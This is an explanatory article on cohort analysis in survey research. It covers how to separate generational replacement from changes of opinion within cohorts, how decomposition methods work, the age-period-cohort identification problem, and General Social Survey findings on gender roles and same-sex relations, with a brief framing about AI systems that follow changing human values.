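# Separating cohort replacement from persuasion when modeling how human values change

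## The ways a population's values can change

Researchers usually describe a population's values by an average, such as the share of adults who approve of some practice. This average can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Either process can produce the same trend, and telling them apart is a central task of cohort analysis, a branch of sociology and demography.

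The table gives invented figures for two countries where support for legal assisted dying rises from 30% to 50% of adults between 2000 and 2020. For simplicity, adulthood runs from age 20 to 79, each twenty-year age group makes up a third of the adults, and nobody migrates.

| Year of birth | Country R, 2000 | Country R, 2020 | Country W, 2000 | Country W, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–1940 | 10% | (dead) | 30% | (dead) |
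| 1941–1960 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 1961–1980 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 1981–2000 | (not yet adult) | 70% | (not yet adult) | 50% |
| All adults | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

In Country R, support for the practice rose by 20 points although nobody changed their opinion. A third of the adults died and were replaced by an equal number of new adults. Only 10% of those who died had supported the practice, compared with 70% of those who replaced them. In Country W, old and young people supported the practice at the same rate as each other at each date, so replacing one with the other had no effect. The whole rise came from changes of opinion at every age.

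A newspaper that had only the bottom row would report the same change in both countries, and would probably attribute it to people changing their minds. Firebaugh (1992) objected in *Where does social change come from?* that many discussions, including academic ones, assume public opinion moves because individuals change their opinions, and overlook the possibility that "public opinion changes because publics change".

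### Cohorts, replacement and persuasion

A cohort is the people born in the same span of years, such as 1961 to 1980. Demographers also use the word more widely. In the encyclopedia entry *Cohort Analysis* (1968), Norman Ryder defined a cohort by any dated event its members share, such as marrying or starting school in the same year. He advised against "generation" as a substitute because it also means the relation between parents and children. The generations journalists write about, such as Baby Boomers and Millennials, are wide birth cohorts. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that has often used these categories, describes their boundaries as guidelines.

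Cohort replacement, or turnover, is change in a population's average caused by some cohorts leaving the population and others entering. Within-cohort change is change over time in the average answer of people born in the same years. Country R had only cohort replacement. In Country W, the average of each cohort present at both dates moved by 20 points.

Persuasion is a lasting change in a person's values caused by reasons, evidence or argument that the person has considered. For example, someone who reads the case for assisted dying, thinks it over and comes to support it has been persuaded. Within-cohort change can also occur without persuasion, as when people start voicing support because their colleagues disapprove of the alternative, or when their views drift with failing health. A cohort's average can even move when none of its members changes. If a cohort has 50 supporters and 50 opponents,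 and ten opponents die while every supporter survives, support rises from 50% to about 56%. Migration can have the same effect by adding people to a cohort or removing them.

Country R and Country W pose different problems for anyone building an AI system meant to follow human values as they change. If every new cohort after 2020 enters Country R at 70%, and still nobody changes their opinion, support will rise to about 63% in 2040 and 70% in 2060 because the less supportive cohorts keep dying. In Country W, support will stay at 50% once people stop changing their minds. The two trends may also differ in moral standing. Support rose in Country R as more supportive cohorts replaced opponents, none of whom had been convinced by an argument. In Country W, some people may have changed their minds after weighing the reasons, and a builder whose system follows them can cite those reasons to defend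 it.

### Age, period and cohort effects

Replacement and within-cohort change describe where a trend shows up. A second set of terms concerns what causes it.

An age effect is the part of a difference that comes from growing older, whatever the year of birth or the date. Pew Research Center uses the example of voting. Young adults vote less than older adults, but they vote more as they age, as the Baby Boomers did. An age effect can change every individual and still leave the population as a whole unchanged. If the mix of ages stays the same, overall turnout does too, because new young adults who rarely vote take the place of those who have grown older.

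A period effect is the part of a difference that comes from events or conditions that affect people of all ages at the same time. For example, trust in government fell among Americans of every generation in the early to mid-1970s, around the time of the Watergate affair and the end of the Vietnam War.

A cohort effect is the part of a difference in values that comes from being born and growing up at a particular time. For example, Americans who came of age during the Great Depression leaned towards the Democratic Party for decades. An event that affects people of all ages, as the Depression did, can have both a period effect and a cohort effect if it influences the young more deeply than the old.

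Cohort effects and cohort replacement are easy to confuse. A cohort effect is a reason people born at different times differ. Cohort replacement is the process by which such a difference changes the population's average, and it takes decades.

Fosse and Winship (2019) stress in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that age, period and cohort effects are each labels for several causes; a birth year, for example, does nothing by itself. Vocabulary, in their example, has plausible causes of all three kinds: people meet more words as they get older and may lose some in old age, radio and television cut into reading for everybody, and later cohorts received more higher education. Separating the three effects in real data is harder than defining them because a person's age follows exactly from the date and the year of birth, so many different combinations of effects fit the same figures.

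### Mannheim and Ryder

The study of turnover as a source of cultural change owes much to the sociologist Karl Mannheim's *The Problem of Generations* (1928). Mannheim imagined a society in which one generation lives forever and no other follows it. Once such a society had settled on a basic attitude, it would probably keep it, unless its members' minds were elastic enough to start afresh at any time. Real societies constantly gain people who meet the inherited culture for the first time. Mannheim called this "fresh contact" and argued that it lets a society drop what is no longer useful and reconsider the rest. He also argued that people interpret later experience through the view of the world they acquired in youth, even if they spend their lives rejecting it.

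Mannheim's work doesn't support the assumption that generational turnover must push values in one direction. He did not think the young were inherently progressive. He recounts the speculation of Auguste Comte, a nineteenth-century philosopher, that longer lives would slow progress and shorter lives would speed it up, because Comte assumed that the old act as a brake. Mannheim rejected that assumption, pointing to German student associations that were less progressive than the old liberals. Nor do people born in the same year necessarily agree. After 1800, young Germans who had lived through the same upheavals split into romantic conservatives and rationalist liberals.

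Mannheim also saw that the young change the old, as when pupils educate their teachers, and that the faster a society changes, the more receptive its older members become to this influence. This complicates the contrast between Country R and Country W, because a new cohort can shift the average directly, by replacement, and indirectly, by changing the minds of people already there.

Ryder made the cohort a standard research tool. Ryder's *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted as a book chapter in 1985) describes a society as persisting through "demographic metabolism", the steady loss of members and intake of new ones. Each new cohort threatens stability because it has yet to learn the society's ways, which also makes it an opportunity for change. Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, write that Ryder's crucial insight was that a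 population's composition can change even if no individual does. They report that Ryder attributed most differences between cohorts to changes *of* individuals and most movement within a cohort to changes *in* individuals.

Ryder thought that adults could change. He reasons in the encyclopedia entry that new cohorts are not a society's only chance to change, because people keep learning new norms throughout life and some upbringings teach flexibility. How much adults do change is still an open question. In *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, Vaisey (2023) contrasts two models. In "active updating", individuals change their views in response to the culture around them. In "settled dispositions", they mostly keep the outlook they have, and culture changes by demographic replacement.

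### Three kinds of survey data

What a researcher can learn about any of this depends on who answers the questions, and how often.

A single survey only lets a researcher compare people of different ages on one date. In Country R in 2000, support stood at 50% among the young, 30% in middle age and 10% among the old. Suppose instead that everybody in a country enters adulthood at 50% support and loses 20 points every twenty years as they age. A survey there in 2000 would give the same three numbers, but overall support would still be 30% in 2020. Ryder called this the double meaning of age, which marks both a person's stage of life and their place in history. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* gives a real example. Younger Americans in 2020 were more likely than their elders to want the government to do more, but no single survey could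 show whether they would still want it at 60.

In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample of people the same question each time. The UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* also allows similar questions, but identical wording is much safer because a change of wording can shift answers by itself. Although the respondents differ, a researcher can pick out the same cohort in each sample. People born from 1961 to 1980 are aged 20 to 39 in a 2000 survey and 40 to 59 in a 2020 one. If their support is still 50%, the country resembles Country R. If it has dropped to 30%, aging may explain the change, but so could events since 2000. Pew says the data should ideally span 50 years or more, long enough for several generations to pass through the same stages of life.

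Repeated cross-sections show only the net change in a cohort. The encyclopedia article *Longitudinal Research* distinguishes this from gross change, the sum of all individual moves. If support is 50% at both dates, it could be that nobody moved, or that 15 people in every 100 stopped supporting the practice and another 15 started. The table for Country R would look the same in either case, so no repeated cross-section could confirm the stipulation that nobody there changed an opinion.

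In a panel study, researchers question the same people several times, so they can separate those two possibilities. Hillygus and Snell (2017) describe measuring change in individuals as the main benefit of panels, and attrition, when people drop out after answering the first time, as one of the main difficulties. If the people who drop out are also those whose values are changing, the population will look more stable than it is. If a panel never recruits new members, new cohorts do not enter it, and researchers cannot measure their effect on the average. Researchers can also see from a panel that a person's answer changed, but not whether reasons, pressure or a misread question changed it.

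### The General Social Survey

Much American work on these questions relies on the General Social Survey (GSS), run by NORC at the University of Chicago. According to NORC's *About the GSS*, the sociologist James A. Davis conceived it in 1971 as a regular record of social change, open to every researcher, and the first round took place in 1972. The survey ran almost every year until 1994 and has run mostly every second year since. The data file for 1972 to 2024 contains 75,699 interviews, and NORC (2026) has invited households to take part in another round.

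The GSS is mainly a repeated cross-section. NORC repeats its core questions, on topics such as gender roles, gun control, confidence in institutions and religious attendance, and avoids changing their wording. The survey has also included panels, from 2006 to 2014 and from 2016 to 2020. A typical early round had about 1,500 respondents. Dividing them among six cohorts leaves about 250 people in each, which gives a margin of error of roughly six percentage points on a question that splits a cohort evenly. A small shift in one cohort between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that its views changed.

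A survey's eligibility rules determine who counts as entering or leaving its population. NORC samples adults living in households, so people enter the GSS population at 18 and leave it by dying, emigrating, or moving into an institution such as a nursing home. Through 2004, the survey covered only people who could answer in English, and since 2006 it has also included Spanish speakers. Some of the difference between rounds before and after that change may come from the survey's wider coverage.

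The interviewing method has also changed. Nearly all interviews were face to face until the pandemic, when the 2021 round moved mainly to the web. The 2022 and 2024 rounds combined web, telephone and in-person interviews. In *What's New in 2024*, NORC asks users to warn readers that shifts in 2021, 2022 and 2024 relative to earlier trends may reflect the new methods as well as real changes in opinion. People may answer more frankly on the web than to an interviewer, and if they do, every cohort's average could jump between 2018 and 2021 even if nobody's values changed.

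## Splitting a trend into cohort replacement and change within cohorts

Researchers with two or more rounds of a survey such as the GSS can split a trend into the part due to cohort replacement and the part due to change within cohorts. They need only each respondent's answer, year of birth and year of interview. The invented figures below show approval of some practice in a country where, as before, the three age groups are equal in size and nobody migrates.

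| Age group | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 60% | 80% |
| 40–59 | 40% | 60% |
| 60–79 | 20% | 40% |
| All adults | 40% | 60% |

Approval rose by 20 points in every age group, although it didn't change within any cohort present at both dates. Each row compares different people, so the rise doesn't show that people of all ages changed their minds. Those aged 20 to 39 in 2000 were 40 to 59 in 2020, and their approval was 60% at both dates. Those aged 40 to 59 in 2000 had moved into the oldest group, and their approval was 40% at both dates. The average rose because a cohort with 20% approval died and one with 80% approval replaced it.

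### Multiplying shares by averages

A population's average answer is the mean of its cohorts' average answers, weighted by each cohort's share of the population. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* (Keskintürk 2026) uses this identity to split any change in the population's average into three terms. A cohort's share is s₀ at the first date and s₁ at the second, and its average answer is m₀ at the first and m₁ at the second.

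1. Composition: add up (s₁ − s₀) × m₀ for the cohorts present at both dates. Then add s₁ × m₁ for each cohort that has entered and subtract s₀ × m₀ for each cohort that has left.
2. Within-cohort change: add up s₀ × (m₁ − m₀) for the cohorts present at both dates.
3. Interaction: add up (s₁ − s₀) × (m₁ − m₀) for the same cohorts.

The three terms always sum to the total change. In the table, the entering cohort adds a third of 80 points and the departing cohort removes a third of 20 points, so the composition term is 20 points. The surviving cohorts kept their shares and their averages, so the other two terms are zero and the entire rise counts as turnover.

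Interaction arises when a cohort's share of adults and its opinions both change. Suppose that in 2000 the young (born 1961–1980) made up 40% of adults, and the middle-aged (born 1941–1960) and the old 30% each. By 2020, deaths have cut the 1941–1960 cohort to 20% of adults, and its approval has risen from 40% to 50%. The 1961–1980 cohort still makes up 40% of adults, with approval still at 60%, and a new cohort makes up the other 40%, with 80% approval. Average approval has risen from 42% to 66%. Of the 24 points, composition accounts for 22, within-cohort change for 3 and interaction for −1. The interaction is negative because the within-cohort term counts the ten-point rise as if it applied to 30% of adults, but by 2020 that cohort made up only 20%.

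Analysts can report the interaction separately or divide it equally between the other two terms, which here would give 21.5 points to turnover and 2.5 to change within cohorts. The choice rarely matters over short intervals because cohort shares change slowly. The composition term is meaningful only when summed across all cohorts. The shrinking cohort, for example, contributes −4 points only because fewer of its members are left.

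### Firebaugh's linear method

Firebaugh also devised a method that needs no grouping of birth years. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, apply it to GSS data. It has four steps:

1. Pool all the surveys and code each answer as a number, such as 1 for approval and 0 for anything else.
2. Regress the answer on survey year and birth year together. The year slope estimates the yearly change among people with the same birth year. The birth-year slope estimates the difference, at any one date, between people born a year apart.
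3. Multiply the year slope by the number of years between the first and last survey. The result is the within-cohort part.
4. Multiply the birth-year slope by the change in the average birth year between the first and last survey. The result is the turnover part.

We can apply this to the invented table by using the midpoint of each cohort (1930, 1950, 1970 or 1990) as the birth year of everyone in it. At both dates, approval rises one point per birth year, so the birth-year slope is 1. Approval within each cohort is the same at both dates, so the year slope is 0. The average birth year rises from 1950 to 1970. Turnover therefore accounts for 1 × 20 = 20 points, and change within cohorts accounts for 0 × 20 = 0.

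The last step multiplies by the change in average birth year, which is easy to confuse with the time elapsed. The average birth year usually rises by less than one year per calendar year, because people live longer and have fewer children than they used to. Kranjac and Wagmiller's estimates imply that it rose by about 41 years among GSS respondents over the 45 years from 1973 to 2018.

The method also assumes straight lines. If the new cohort in the table had entered at 60% instead of 80%, the average would have risen by 13.3 points, all from turnover. The regression would instead assign 15 points to turnover and −1.7 to change within cohorts, because a single slope cannot fit a difference between cohorts that has stopped growing. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, warns that theory predicts curved trends under fairly general conditions and advises using linear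 models cautiously, "if at all". Plotting each cohort's average over time will usually show whether the assumption is reasonable.

Neither method identifies causes. Kranjac and Wagmiller point out that the turnover part mixes cohort and age effects, and the within-cohort part mixes period and age effects.

### Results for gender roles and same-sex relations

Firebaugh's own study of gender-role attitudes used GSS data from 1972 to 1988. Cohort replacement and individual change both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views, but the contribution of cohort replacement was steady while that of individual change varied erratically between surveys. Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman (2011) followed the same attitudes for longer in *The End of the Gender Revolution?* and found that cohort replacement explained about half of the rise in egalitarian views between 1974 and 1994.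 The trend then flattened, and differences between cohorts do not explain the later pattern well.

Attitudes to same-sex relations moved much further. Kranjac and Wagmiller used answers from 39,772 GSS respondents on whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were wrong, and counted only "not wrong at all" as acceptance. They chose their three periods to match stages in the American debate: the years before attitudes began to liberalize, a decade of open conflict, and the years in which states and then the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage.

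| Period | Rise in acceptance (points) | Within-cohort part (share of rise) | Turnover part (share of rise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 (−131%) | 4.8 (137%) |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 (57%) | 4.9 (29%) |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 (79%) | 8.2 (31%) |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | 27.2 (58%) | 17.4 (37%) |

The two parts do not add up exactly to the total because straight lines only approximate the course of opinion. The shares for 1973 to 1991 look implausible because the total change is so small. Acceptance barely changed in those years because more accepting cohorts were replacing less accepting ones while the cohorts already present were becoming less accepting. Dividing by such a small total inflates the shares, so points are a safer guide than percentages of the total.

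The yearly rates of the two parts show the same contrast that Firebaugh found for gender roles. Turnover added about 0.3 points a year in the first period, 0.4 in the second and 0.5 in the third, while change within cohorts went from −0.3 points a year to 0.9 and then 1.3. James Davis, who founded the GSS, called differences between cohorts the social climate and trends within them the social weather.

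The estimates depend partly on how the researchers coded the answers. When Kranjac and Wagmiller used all four response categories instead of a yes-or-no measure, turnover's share over the whole period rose from 37% to 45%. They also held constant the population's race and ethnicity, family structure, region, education, political views and religious attendance. This reduced the turnover part by 46% over the whole period and hardly affected change within cohorts. So nearly half of the turnover effect reflects differences between later and earlier cohorts, such as longer schooling or less churchgoing. This portion still counts as turnover, but a model that omits those characteristics cannot be used to predict what will happen if they stop changing.

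### Comparing many topics at once

Same-sex relations may be unusual. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, looked for a pattern across 56 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running set of national surveys, using data from eight countries between 1981 and 2020. To measure how sensitive each question was, they asked 802 people in those countries how hard it would be for most people in their country to discuss the topic. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide scored high in most places.

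They then fitted two models to each question in each country. The first predicts a person's answer from cohort alone, and the second also lets every cohort's average move in a straight line over time. They divided the variance the first model explains by the variance the second explains, which gives a ratio between 0 and 1. A ratio near 1 means that allowing cohorts to change their views explains almost no additional variance.

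The ratio was higher for more sensitive topics, by about 0.15 for each standard deviation of sensitivity, which the researchers regard as a modest effect. Sensitivity did not clearly predict how far opinion had moved overall. The researchers suggest that people may hold views on sensitive topics more deeply, or may rarely hear what others think and so have little reason to reconsider, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. The eight countries do not include India, China or any country with a Muslim majority.

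This ratio is not the share of a trend that comes from turnover. In Country W, from the previous section, opinion changed at every age and turnover contributed nothing, yet the ratio would be 0.33. Surveys there include the oldest cohort only in 2000, when support was 30%, and the newest only in 2020, when it was 50%, so the cohort-only model treats part of the change over time as a difference between cohorts. The distortion is smaller when surveys follow each cohort for longer. It also matters less when comparing topics, because all the questions in a country come from the same set of surveys.

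Hout measured explained variance too, in 283 GSS variables covering attitudes, behavior and identities between 1972 and 2018. For 195 of them (69%), differences between cohorts explained more variance than differences between survey years. For the question that Kranjac and Wagmiller used, cohort scores 0.20 on Hout's scale and survey year 0.15, yet they attribute most of the trend to change within cohorts. Both results can be correct, because a wide and lasting gap between old and young raises the variance that cohort explains at every date but moves the average only as fast as people die and come of age. The decomposition in points is therefore the better measure of how far turnover moved a population.

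Variance measures can still help determine whether birth year or date is the better predictor, including in data other than opinion surveys. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. The author's year of birth better explained 54.7% of the variance that time explained.

### Deaths, migration and births

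The amount of turnover varies with how long people live, where they move and who has children.

Turnover slows when people live longer. If half of the oldest cohort in the invented table had survived to 2020, the average would have reached about 54% instead of 60%, without anyone changing their opinion. Differences in death rates between cohorts therefore belong to the turnover part.

If supporters and opponents in the same cohort die at different rates, the cohort's average opinion shifts, and both methods count that shift as within-cohort change. Keskintürk's method therefore assumes that death, migration and willingness to answer surveys are unrelated to opinion within each cohort.

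Migration can affect both parts. Suppose a cohort has 100 members, 40% of whom approve of a policy, and 25 immigrants of the same ages arrive, 80% of whom approve. The cohort's average rises to 48%, which would count as eight points of change within the cohort in a decomposition. The cohort also makes up a larger share of the population, which alters the composition term. Hout found signs of such an effect in American racial attitudes. The liberal trends were notably smaller after Hout adjusted for education, race and ethnicity, immigration and other characteristics, and Hout suggests that growth in the Hispanic and Asian populations had reduced prejudice nationally. Where the sample is large enough, researchers can check for this by treating immigrants and the native-born as separate groups within each cohort.

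Unequal birth rates can make certain values more common in the next cohort than among its parents, if people with those values have more children and children tend to take after their parents. Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, estimated the size of this effect in the United States, using GSS answers given between 2004 and 2018 by 12,017 adults aged 25 and over. People from large families were more likely to oppose abortion and same-sex marriage.

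Their method weights each respondent by one divided by the number of children in the family they grew up in, so that every family counts once. Suppose 100 families have one child each and 100 have four. If 30% of the only children and 50% of the others oppose a practice, then 46% of all 500 children oppose it. Weighting each family equally gives 40%, so the difference in family size has added six points.

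In the real data, 57% of respondents opposed abortion on request, compared with 53% after the reweighting. Opposition to same-sex marriage was 41% in the real data and 38% after the reweighting. Overall opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58% to 25% over the period, but the contribution of family size did not shrink with it. By 2018, family size accounted for 7.9 million of the 54.8 million adults who were opposed.

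These estimates describe how differences in family size change the makeup of the population. Vogl and Freese do not claim that having siblings makes anyone conservative. Larger families tend to be more religious and less educated, which explains most of the link between siblings and conservatism. The estimates assume that people from each size of family would have held the same views even if family sizes had been equal.

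Most of this effect operates within cohorts, by raising the level of opposition with which each one enters adulthood. A standard decomposition cannot show it separately. On same-sex marriage, the effect worked against the general trend, so the turnover component in such a study is what remains after higher fertility among conservatives has offset some of the change. Differences in death rates did little to counteract the fertility effect. Vogl and Freese found no relation between mortality and views on abortion. Opponents of same-sex marriage died at higher rates, but the difference was too small to matter much.

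The fertility gap also varies by country and generation. *Demographic differences in fertility linked to generational shifts in the political landscape* (Dolan, 2024) reports a study by Martin Fieder and Susanne Huber in which conservatives had more children than liberals in most of the European countries examined. People on the left had more children in Israel, which the data also covered, and the link was weak or inconsistent in Sweden. In the grandparents' generation, left-leaning people in many countries came from the larger families. A model should therefore use an estimate for the country and period it covers.

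### How cohort width and period alter the shares

Wide cohorts can make turnover look like change within cohorts. Suppose an analyst sorts the people in the 60/40/20 table into two cohorts, born 1921–1960 and 1961–2000. The older cohort's average appears to rise from 30% to 40% because its less approving half has died. The younger cohort's average appears to rise from 60% to 70% because its more approving half has come of age. The share-times-average method then assigns 10 points to turnover and 10 to change within cohorts, whereas with the original grouping it assigned all 20 to turnover. The generations journalists use are fifteen to twenty years wide, so they carry a milder version of the same risk.

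Narrow cohorts can contain very few people. Keskintürk sorts GSS respondents into five-year bands, and the oldest band in the earliest surveys contains five people. When the measure is explained variance, having more cohort categories than survey years also gives cohort more chances to fit the data. Hout had 118 birth years but only 32 survey years, and so merged the birth years into 32 groups. One check is to repeat the analysis with narrower bands until the split changes by no more than sampling error would explain.

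The choice of period can matter just as much. Keskintürk's example is support for laws against interracial marriage, which fell from 37% of GSS respondents in the early 1970s to 16% in the early 1990s. Composition accounts for about 56% of the decline over those two decades, but its share between successive five-year periods was 41%, 96%, 61% and 36%. Some of this variation is probably noise, since random differences in who is sampled affect both parts.

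The choice of start date can also change the split. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures, change within cohorts accounts for 58% of the rise in acceptance of same-sex relations from 1973 to 2018. If we start in 1991 instead, by adding up their two later periods, the share rises to 70%, because this leaves out the years when cohorts were becoming less accepting.

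## Why age, period and cohort effects cannot be told apart from the data alone

In the 60/40/20 table, the whole rise in approval came from cohort replacement, but the table does not show why the cohorts differed. The newest adults may have grown up with values they will hold for life, or they may approve because they are young, in which case their approval could fade as they age.

### Two explanations of the same table

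Suppose each cohort enters adulthood with approval 20 points higher than the cohort before it, and nobody changes their mind afterwards. The four cohorts then stay at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for life. This cohort explanation reproduces every figure in the table.

An explanation based on aging also reproduces every figure, without any differences between cohorts. Suppose events between 2000 and 2020 raise approval by 20 points among people of every age, but growing 20 years older lowers it by 20 points. People aged 20 to 39 in 2000 start at 60%, gain 20 points from events, lose 20 through aging, and are still at 60% in 2020. People aged 20 to 39 in 2020 are as old as the first group was in 2000, so their approval differs from that group's original 60% only by the 20 points from events, and 80% of them approve.

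Approval in the youngest cohort will stay at 80% if the cohort explanation is right, but it will fall to 60% by 2040 if the aging explanation is right and events stop pushing approval upwards after 2020.

Many other combinations fit just as well. The table below lists five of them, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Effect of 20 years of aging | Effect of 20 years of events | Effect of being born 20 years later |
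|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts only | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Aging and events cancel | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| All three matter | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| Aging raises approval | +10 | −10 | +30 |
| Later cohorts approve less | −30 | +30 | −10 |

In the bottom row, being born later lowers approval, although the young approve more than the old in both surveys. Fannon and Nielsen (2018), in *Age-period cohort models*, give an invented example with the same reversal and warn against reading the graph of any one effect on its own. Two researchers who published only their cohort graphs could report opposite trends from the same data.

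A British study of religion by Voas and Chaves, which Fannon and Nielsen discuss, found that religious affiliation within each cohort stayed roughly level over time and that each later cohort was less religious than the one before. Voas and Chaves reasoned that either only cohorts mattered or the effects of age and period cancelled exactly, and they rejected exact cancellation as implausible. This argument is sensible, but it depends on a judgment about coincidences that no survey can check. It is also weaker when affiliation within cohorts is only roughly level, because the two effects then need to cancel only roughly.

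### The algebra

Let a, p and c stand for the three effects in the table's columns: a for 20 years of aging, p for 20 years of events and c for being born 20 years later. If each effect is a straight line, and we count time in steps of 20 years, the predicted approval of any group is:

constant + a × age + p × date + c × birth year

Age equals date minus birth year, so age − date + birth year is zero for everybody. We can therefore add any multiple of that quantity to the prediction without changing it. Adding v times the quantity gives:

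constant + (a + v) × age + (p − v) × date + (c + v) × birth year

The identification problem is that we can change the three effects this way without changing any prediction, whatever number we choose for v. For example, setting v to −20 turns the cohort explanation (0, 0, +20) into the aging explanation (−20, +20, 0).

Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, stresses that the problem is conceptual as well as mathematical. Researchers would normally isolate the effect of one variable by varying it while holding the others constant, but age cannot vary when date and birth year are fixed. Bell remarks that breaking this link would take a time machine or a technology for changing people's ages.

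### What each comparison measures

Every survey design measures a combination of two effects.

| Comparison | What it measures | Result in the 60/40/20 table |
|---|---|---|
| People 20 years apart in age, in one survey | a − c | −20 |
| One cohort, 20 years apart | a + p | 0 |
| The whole population, 20 years apart, with the same mix of ages | p + c | +20 |

In a single survey, people who are 20 years older were also born 20 years earlier, so the gap between older and younger people combines aging and cohort effects. When researchers follow one cohort over time, its members get older as the date changes, so any change in their values combines aging and period effects. When researchers compare populations with the same mix of ages at two dates, the later population was also born later, so the difference combines period and cohort effects.

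Any one of these results follows from the other two, since (a + p) − (a − c) = p + c. A researcher who has all three therefore has only two independent facts about three unknowns.

Graphs can hide this. If we plot the table with age along the bottom and join the points from each survey, the lines slope down, and aging appears to reduce approval. If we join the points for each cohort instead, the lines are flat, and aging appears to have no effect. Bell warns that drawing the lines either way can lead readers to assume, perhaps without noticing, that one of the other effects is zero.

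### Turnover in a country where nothing changes

The same algebra shows what Firebaugh's linear method measures. The method predicts answers from survey year and birth year, and leaves age out. If we replace age with date minus birth year, the prediction becomes:

constant + (a + p) × date + (c − a) × birth year

The within-cohort part of a trend therefore measures a + p. The turnover part measures c − a, so it equals the cohort effect only if aging has no effect.

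In a hypothetical country, approval is 60% among the young, 40% in middle age and 20% among the old, in both 2000 and 2020. Cohorts do not differ at the same age, and events have no effect. Each cohort's approval falls 20 points every 20 years as its members age, while overall approval stays at 40%. Firebaugh's method gives +20 points from turnover and −20 from change within cohorts. The share-times-average method gives +13.3 and −13.3, because it counts within-cohort change only for the two-thirds of adults who were present at both dates.

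The arithmetic is correct in both cases, because approval was 20% among the people who died and 60% among those who replaced them. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the new cohort brought new values with it. An analyst who concluded this and also expected the decline within cohorts to stop would forecast a rise in approval that would not happen.

In the General Social Survey (GSS) figures on attitudes to same-sex relations for 1973 to 1991, turnover and change within cohorts almost cancelled out. People may have become less accepting as they aged, or later cohorts may have been more accepting while events in those years made everybody less so. The decomposition gives the same figures in either case.

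Rodgers (1990) debated this kind of decomposition with Firebaugh in *Interpreting the components of time trends*. According to Bell, Rodgers objected that the components are often meaningless because nobody can know which age, period and cohort effects produced them. The pure-aging example supports that objection when someone treats turnover as a cause, but the components still describe how far turnover moved the average. Fosse (2023) defends this kind of descriptive approach, arguing that Ryder aimed to distinguish trends within cohorts from trends between them, which does not require separating the three effects.

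Firebaugh's turnover component measures the cohort effect minus the age effect (c − a). Bell describes it as a mixture of cohort and period effects, but that description fits p + c.

### What the data do settle

The data still rule out most conceivable explanations. They fix the sums in the table of comparisons and the predicted approval of every group, which is the same under every explanation that fits the data. Fosse and Winship picture every possible combination of the three effects as a point in three-dimensional space. The data restrict the true combination to a single straight line in that space.

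A theory is wrong if no point on the line fits it. In the 60/40/20 table, a + p is zero, so if aging has any effect, events must have an equal and opposite one. This rules out a theory that approval rises with all three of age, date and year of birth. Each of the three effects can be positive or negative, which gives eight combinations, and only three of them fit this table. Fosse and Winship show that the data always rule out at least four of the eight.

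The data can show how a trend bends. Suppose that in one explanation, aging changes support by −20 points between youth and middle age and by −10 points between middle age and old age. Another explanation that fits the data equally well adds 20 points to each change, making them 0 and +10. In both, the second change is 10 points higher than the first. A researcher can therefore be sure that the age pattern bends upward, but not whether support falls more slowly in later life or holds steady and then rises. Bell makes the same point about U-shaped curves. The true effect of aging may be U-shaped, or it may be a steep line with a slight bend.

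Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady trends. Fannon and Nielsen suggest measuring the effect of the financial crisis on consumption by comparing the change from 2008 to 2009 with the change from 2007 to 2008. A steady trend adds the same amount to both changes, so it cancels out. The same method could show whether approval of a practice jumped in the year of a court ruling. Distinctive cohorts can stand out in a similar way. Bell cites research on twentieth-century mortality that found period effects from the two world wars and cohort effects from the 1918 influenza pandemic.

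All of this assumes that the three effects add up, so that an event shifts people's values by the same amount at every age. If a war or a depression affects the young more than the old, the model needs terms for the interaction between age and period. Fosse and Winship note that each such term adds to the identification problem.

### Assumptions that look harmless

Statistical software can still produce separate estimates of age, period and cohort effects, but only if the analyst or the method adds a condition that selects one of the many solutions that fit the data equally well.

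Analysts commonly impose the condition that two neighboring groups have the same effect. If an analyst of the 60/40/20 table assumes that being middle-aged has the same effect as being young, the software will return the cohort explanation. If the analyst assumes instead that the two oldest cohorts do not differ, the software will return the aging explanation. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so the analyst cannot use the fit to tell which assumption was right.

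Assuming that two groups don't differ can seem trivial when they are only a year apart. Fosse and Winship quote Rodgers's warning that such an assumption is in fact "exquisitely precise", because small errors in it multiply. If two neighboring birth years differ by 0.3 points and the analyst assumes they don't, the estimated cohort trend will be wrong by 0.3 points a year, or 18 points across 60 years of births.

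Grouping people by decade or five-year band has a similar effect. A respondent's cohort and the survey date then give only a range of possible ages, so the software no longer detects an exact relation between age, date and birth year. Bell points out that the grouping has only introduced a little measurement error, which then determines the estimates.

### The intrinsic estimator

Some methods choose the condition automatically. The intrinsic estimator, which Wenjiang Fu, Yang Yang and Kenneth Land developed, selects the set of effects with the smallest sum of squares from all the sets that fit the data equally well. There is no general reason to expect the true effects of aging, events and upbringing to be as small as possible.

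What counts as closest to zero depends on how the analyst writes the effects down, which statisticians call the coding. An analyst can express each group's effect as a deviation from the average, so that the effects sum to zero, or as a difference from a chosen reference group. In an ordinary regression the choice makes no difference to the conclusions, just as it makes no difference to the height of a building whether we measure its roof and its base from sea level or from the street. With the intrinsic estimator, it does make a difference. Applying the estimator to the 60/40/20 table gives these results:

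| Coding | Aging | Events | Being born later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects sum to zero | −13.75 | +13.75 | +6.25 |
| Reference groups: youngest age, first survey, oldest cohort | −10 | +10 | +10 |
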